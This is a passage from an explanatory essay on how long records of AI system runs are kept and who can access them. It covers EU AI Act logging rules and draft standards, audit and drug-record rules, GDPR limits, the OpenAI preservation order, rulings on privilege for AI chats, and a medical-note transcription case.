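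Suppose a company uses a covered system to rank job applicants and rejects a woman in January 2028. In September she reads that the system undervalued part-time work. If the company kept its logs for only six months, the records of her ranking are gone. She could argue that six months was too short for a hiring system, since the period has to suit the system's purpose, but winning that argument wouldn't recover the logs. If challenges arrived evenly over the three years after a decision, a six-month log would still exist for one challenge in six.

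Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs they control. When the software runs on the vendor's servers, the company using it may hold very few of the logs. Under a separate rule, banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law.

### Two unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one written around Article 12. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act.

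In June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comments (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The international standard has probably been finished since then, because DIN, the German standards body, calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on an undated project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The same page describes the European version as a final draft.

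Neither yet gives providers the legal presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, listed one standard under the Act as published and the rest as under development. That standard covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

The catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have agreed to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the comment round goes well. In that case, comments from the round will have to wait for the next version, so a published standard may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. The deadlines won't move, because the legislator set them independently of the standards.

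The European draft confirms that Article 12 has a narrow aim. It describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning", so that an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring system could pass this test even if no one knew why it rejected a particular applicant.

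The draft's retention requirement is stricter than the Act's minimum. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to plan for logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For a medical system, that could mean years. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a log that follows this definition could record that a required approval never came, which a list of completed actions can't show.

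The international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists a user's request and its outcome among the triggers for a log entry, so it could capture more about individual outputs. But the details it calls for in an entry are better suited to recording breakdowns than plausible mistakes. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, mentions error codes, severity, failed operations and retries. A model that writes 3.6% instead of 3.8% produces no error code. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use.

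### Audit files and medicines

Rules in auditing and medicines regulation are written for individual pieces of work, so they are better suited to checking a single document later. The PCAOB's AS 1215 sets when an audit file becomes final. The board has cut the time firms have to assemble the file after releasing a report from 45 days to 14, with an extra year for smaller firms to adapt. After the deadline, a firm may add to the file but not remove anything, and it must record the date of each addition, who prepared it, and the reason for it.

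These rules apply to AI material only if it is in the file. If staff save the prompt and model version there, as the FRC suggests, both last as long as the other working papers, but anything left only in a vendor's chat history is subject to the vendor's deletion schedule. Staff may delete a superseded AI draft before the file closes, unless it contains significant information that contradicts the conclusion.

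In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records that other drug rules require. These records must have a secure, computer-generated audit trail showing the time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier value, so if a laboratory corrects a result from 76 to 72, the 76 must stay readable. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Food and Drug Administration inspectors may read and copy the audit trail.

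In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a revision of Annex 11, its rules on computer systems in medicines manufacturing, and on a new Annex 22 on AI. The draft of Annex 22 excluded language models from critical manufacturing tasks. Under the draft, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision should keep records of that person's work, and may have to review every output. This is sensible, because a company without a measured error rate needs evidence about each individual case.

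### Reasons to keep less

A system may receive a patient's whole medical file to write five lines about her, and the run record then holds a second copy of that file. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. A legal duty to keep records or a pending claim is a good reason to hold them, while the possibility that an auditor might ask for them one day is a much weaker one. Data protection law can override even the AI Act's six-month retention requirement.

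Old records are also a security risk. An organisation with 100,000 runs a year holds 50,000 records at any time if it deletes them after six months, and 700,000 if it waits seven years, so an intruder could steal fourteen times as many. Storing text costs little, but somebody may have to read the records to remove trade secrets and other people's details before handing them to a legal opponent. At two minutes per record, reading 100,000 records takes more than 3,300 hours.

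Owners of records may also fear that an opponent will use them, a concern Axon acknowledged when it explained why it didn't keep police drafts. The fear is reasonable, but deletion also destroys evidence that would have cleared the owner. If the bank's ledger query was right and an analyst mistyped the figure, the run record protects everyone else by showing that the error came after the query. In American federal courts, deletion is also risky once a lawsuit is foreseeable. If a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to that party.

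### A court order to stop deleting

OpenAI's experience in 2025 is relevant to anyone who relies on a vendor's promise to delete records. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, partly over articles that ChatGPT allegedly reproduced. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats.

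On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. It still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

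The dispute then moved from preservation to access. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and disclose only relevant chats. Removing names only partly protects privacy, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in the conversations.

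The preservation order didn't cover business customers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing their data. Dai and colleagues confirmed their run records against the vendor's copy, but a bank with such a contract had no such copy.

### Chats with a machine and advice from a lawyer

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communication with a lawyer from disclosure, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Two American rulings from February 2026 show that courts have not settled how either applies to AI chats.

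In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant facing fraud charges had used the chatbot Claude to work on his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could see them because Claude isn't a lawyer, the terms of the consumer service gave the defendant little reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The court refused the company's demand for the material, treating ChatGPT as a tool she used to prepare her own work.

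The facts differ enough for both to be right. An organisation is safer assuming that an opponent may one day read an employee's prompts, unless a lawyer directed the work and the vendor contract keeps it confidential. This gives staff a reason to write prompts carefully, but it may also drive them to tools that leave no record with the employer.

### A medical note without its recording

The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that the company Nabla deleted recordings of medical consultations after its software had drafted notes from them, for what it called data safety reasons. The software was built on the speech recognition model Whisper, which researchers had found sometimes invented words nobody had said. Once a recording was deleted, nobody could check the note against it.

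Suppose a patient says, "No, chest pain at night," but the software's note reads, "No chest pain at night." The doctor has 20 patients that day and signs the note. Six months later the patient has a heart attack. If the software kept only a transcript, the transcript may contain the same mistake, because the note came from it.

There is still a serious case for deleting recordings. Patients tell doctors things they wouldn't want on tape, often about other people, and some would say less if they knew the tape would be kept. A clinic could keep the recording for a few weeks, send the patient the note at once and invite corrections. This would catch errors that the patient notices and cares about, but probably not the ones that seem unimportant until the heart attack.

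### What the compromises lose

One compromise is to encrypt each record with its own key and leave the key with someone outside the organisation. The organisation stores text it can't read, and the key holder opens a record when a court or regulator asks. To delete a record, the key holder destroys its key, which also makes every backup copy unreadable. Anyone who needs the record later can't recover it, and losing a key by accident has the same effect. The keys also have to be independent of each other, unlike those in the Agent Flight Recorder, or someone could undo the deletion.

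A cheaper option is to delete the content and keep its hash, but this helps only if someone, such as the patient, still has a copy to compare with it. Hashes of short entries may not protect privacy. A century contains about 36,500 birth dates, so anyone with a laptop can hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing prevents this, but the owner has to keep the number for as long as it wants to use the hash, and then delete the number.

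The third compromise is to keep the record for as long as the document is kept, as California does for police reports and Part 11 does for drug records. The evidence behind a document then exists while the document can still affect someone. This seems the best default for documents about a particular person. It works less well for a published study, which people may cite for decades, and it keeps bystanders' details for as long as the rest of the record. It can also give an organisation a reason to withdraw an embarrassing report early, if the record can be deleted a set time after withdrawal.

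### Who can ask for the record

Keeping a record doesn't give outsiders a right to read it. The organisation that runs the system normally has access, although it may need the vendor's help. Article 21 of the AI Act lets an authority demand a high-risk system's logs from the provider through a reasoned request. Audit and medicines inspectors have similar powers over records in their fields.

As VDE summarises it, the draft international logging standard lets other outsiders see logs only if they have the necessary permissions and guarantee to store the logs securely and later delete them. A large auditor can easily give that guarantee, but a rejected job applicant may find it hard.

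A party to an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant records from the other side if the burden of producing them is proportionate to the case. Most European countries allow much less. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, narrows the gap for some victims. Someone with a plausible claim that defective software injured her can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't help the applicant either.

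She can still ask the company, under Article 86 of the AI Act, for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. But she can't check that explanation without the records. The GDPR also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which should include what the system wrote about her, but not necessarily all the surrounding records. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, but generally not who they were.

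The GDPR also lets her require the company to keep her data when it no longer needs them but she needs them for a legal claim. She has to ask while the data still exist, and the January logs are already gone when she reads about the fault in September.
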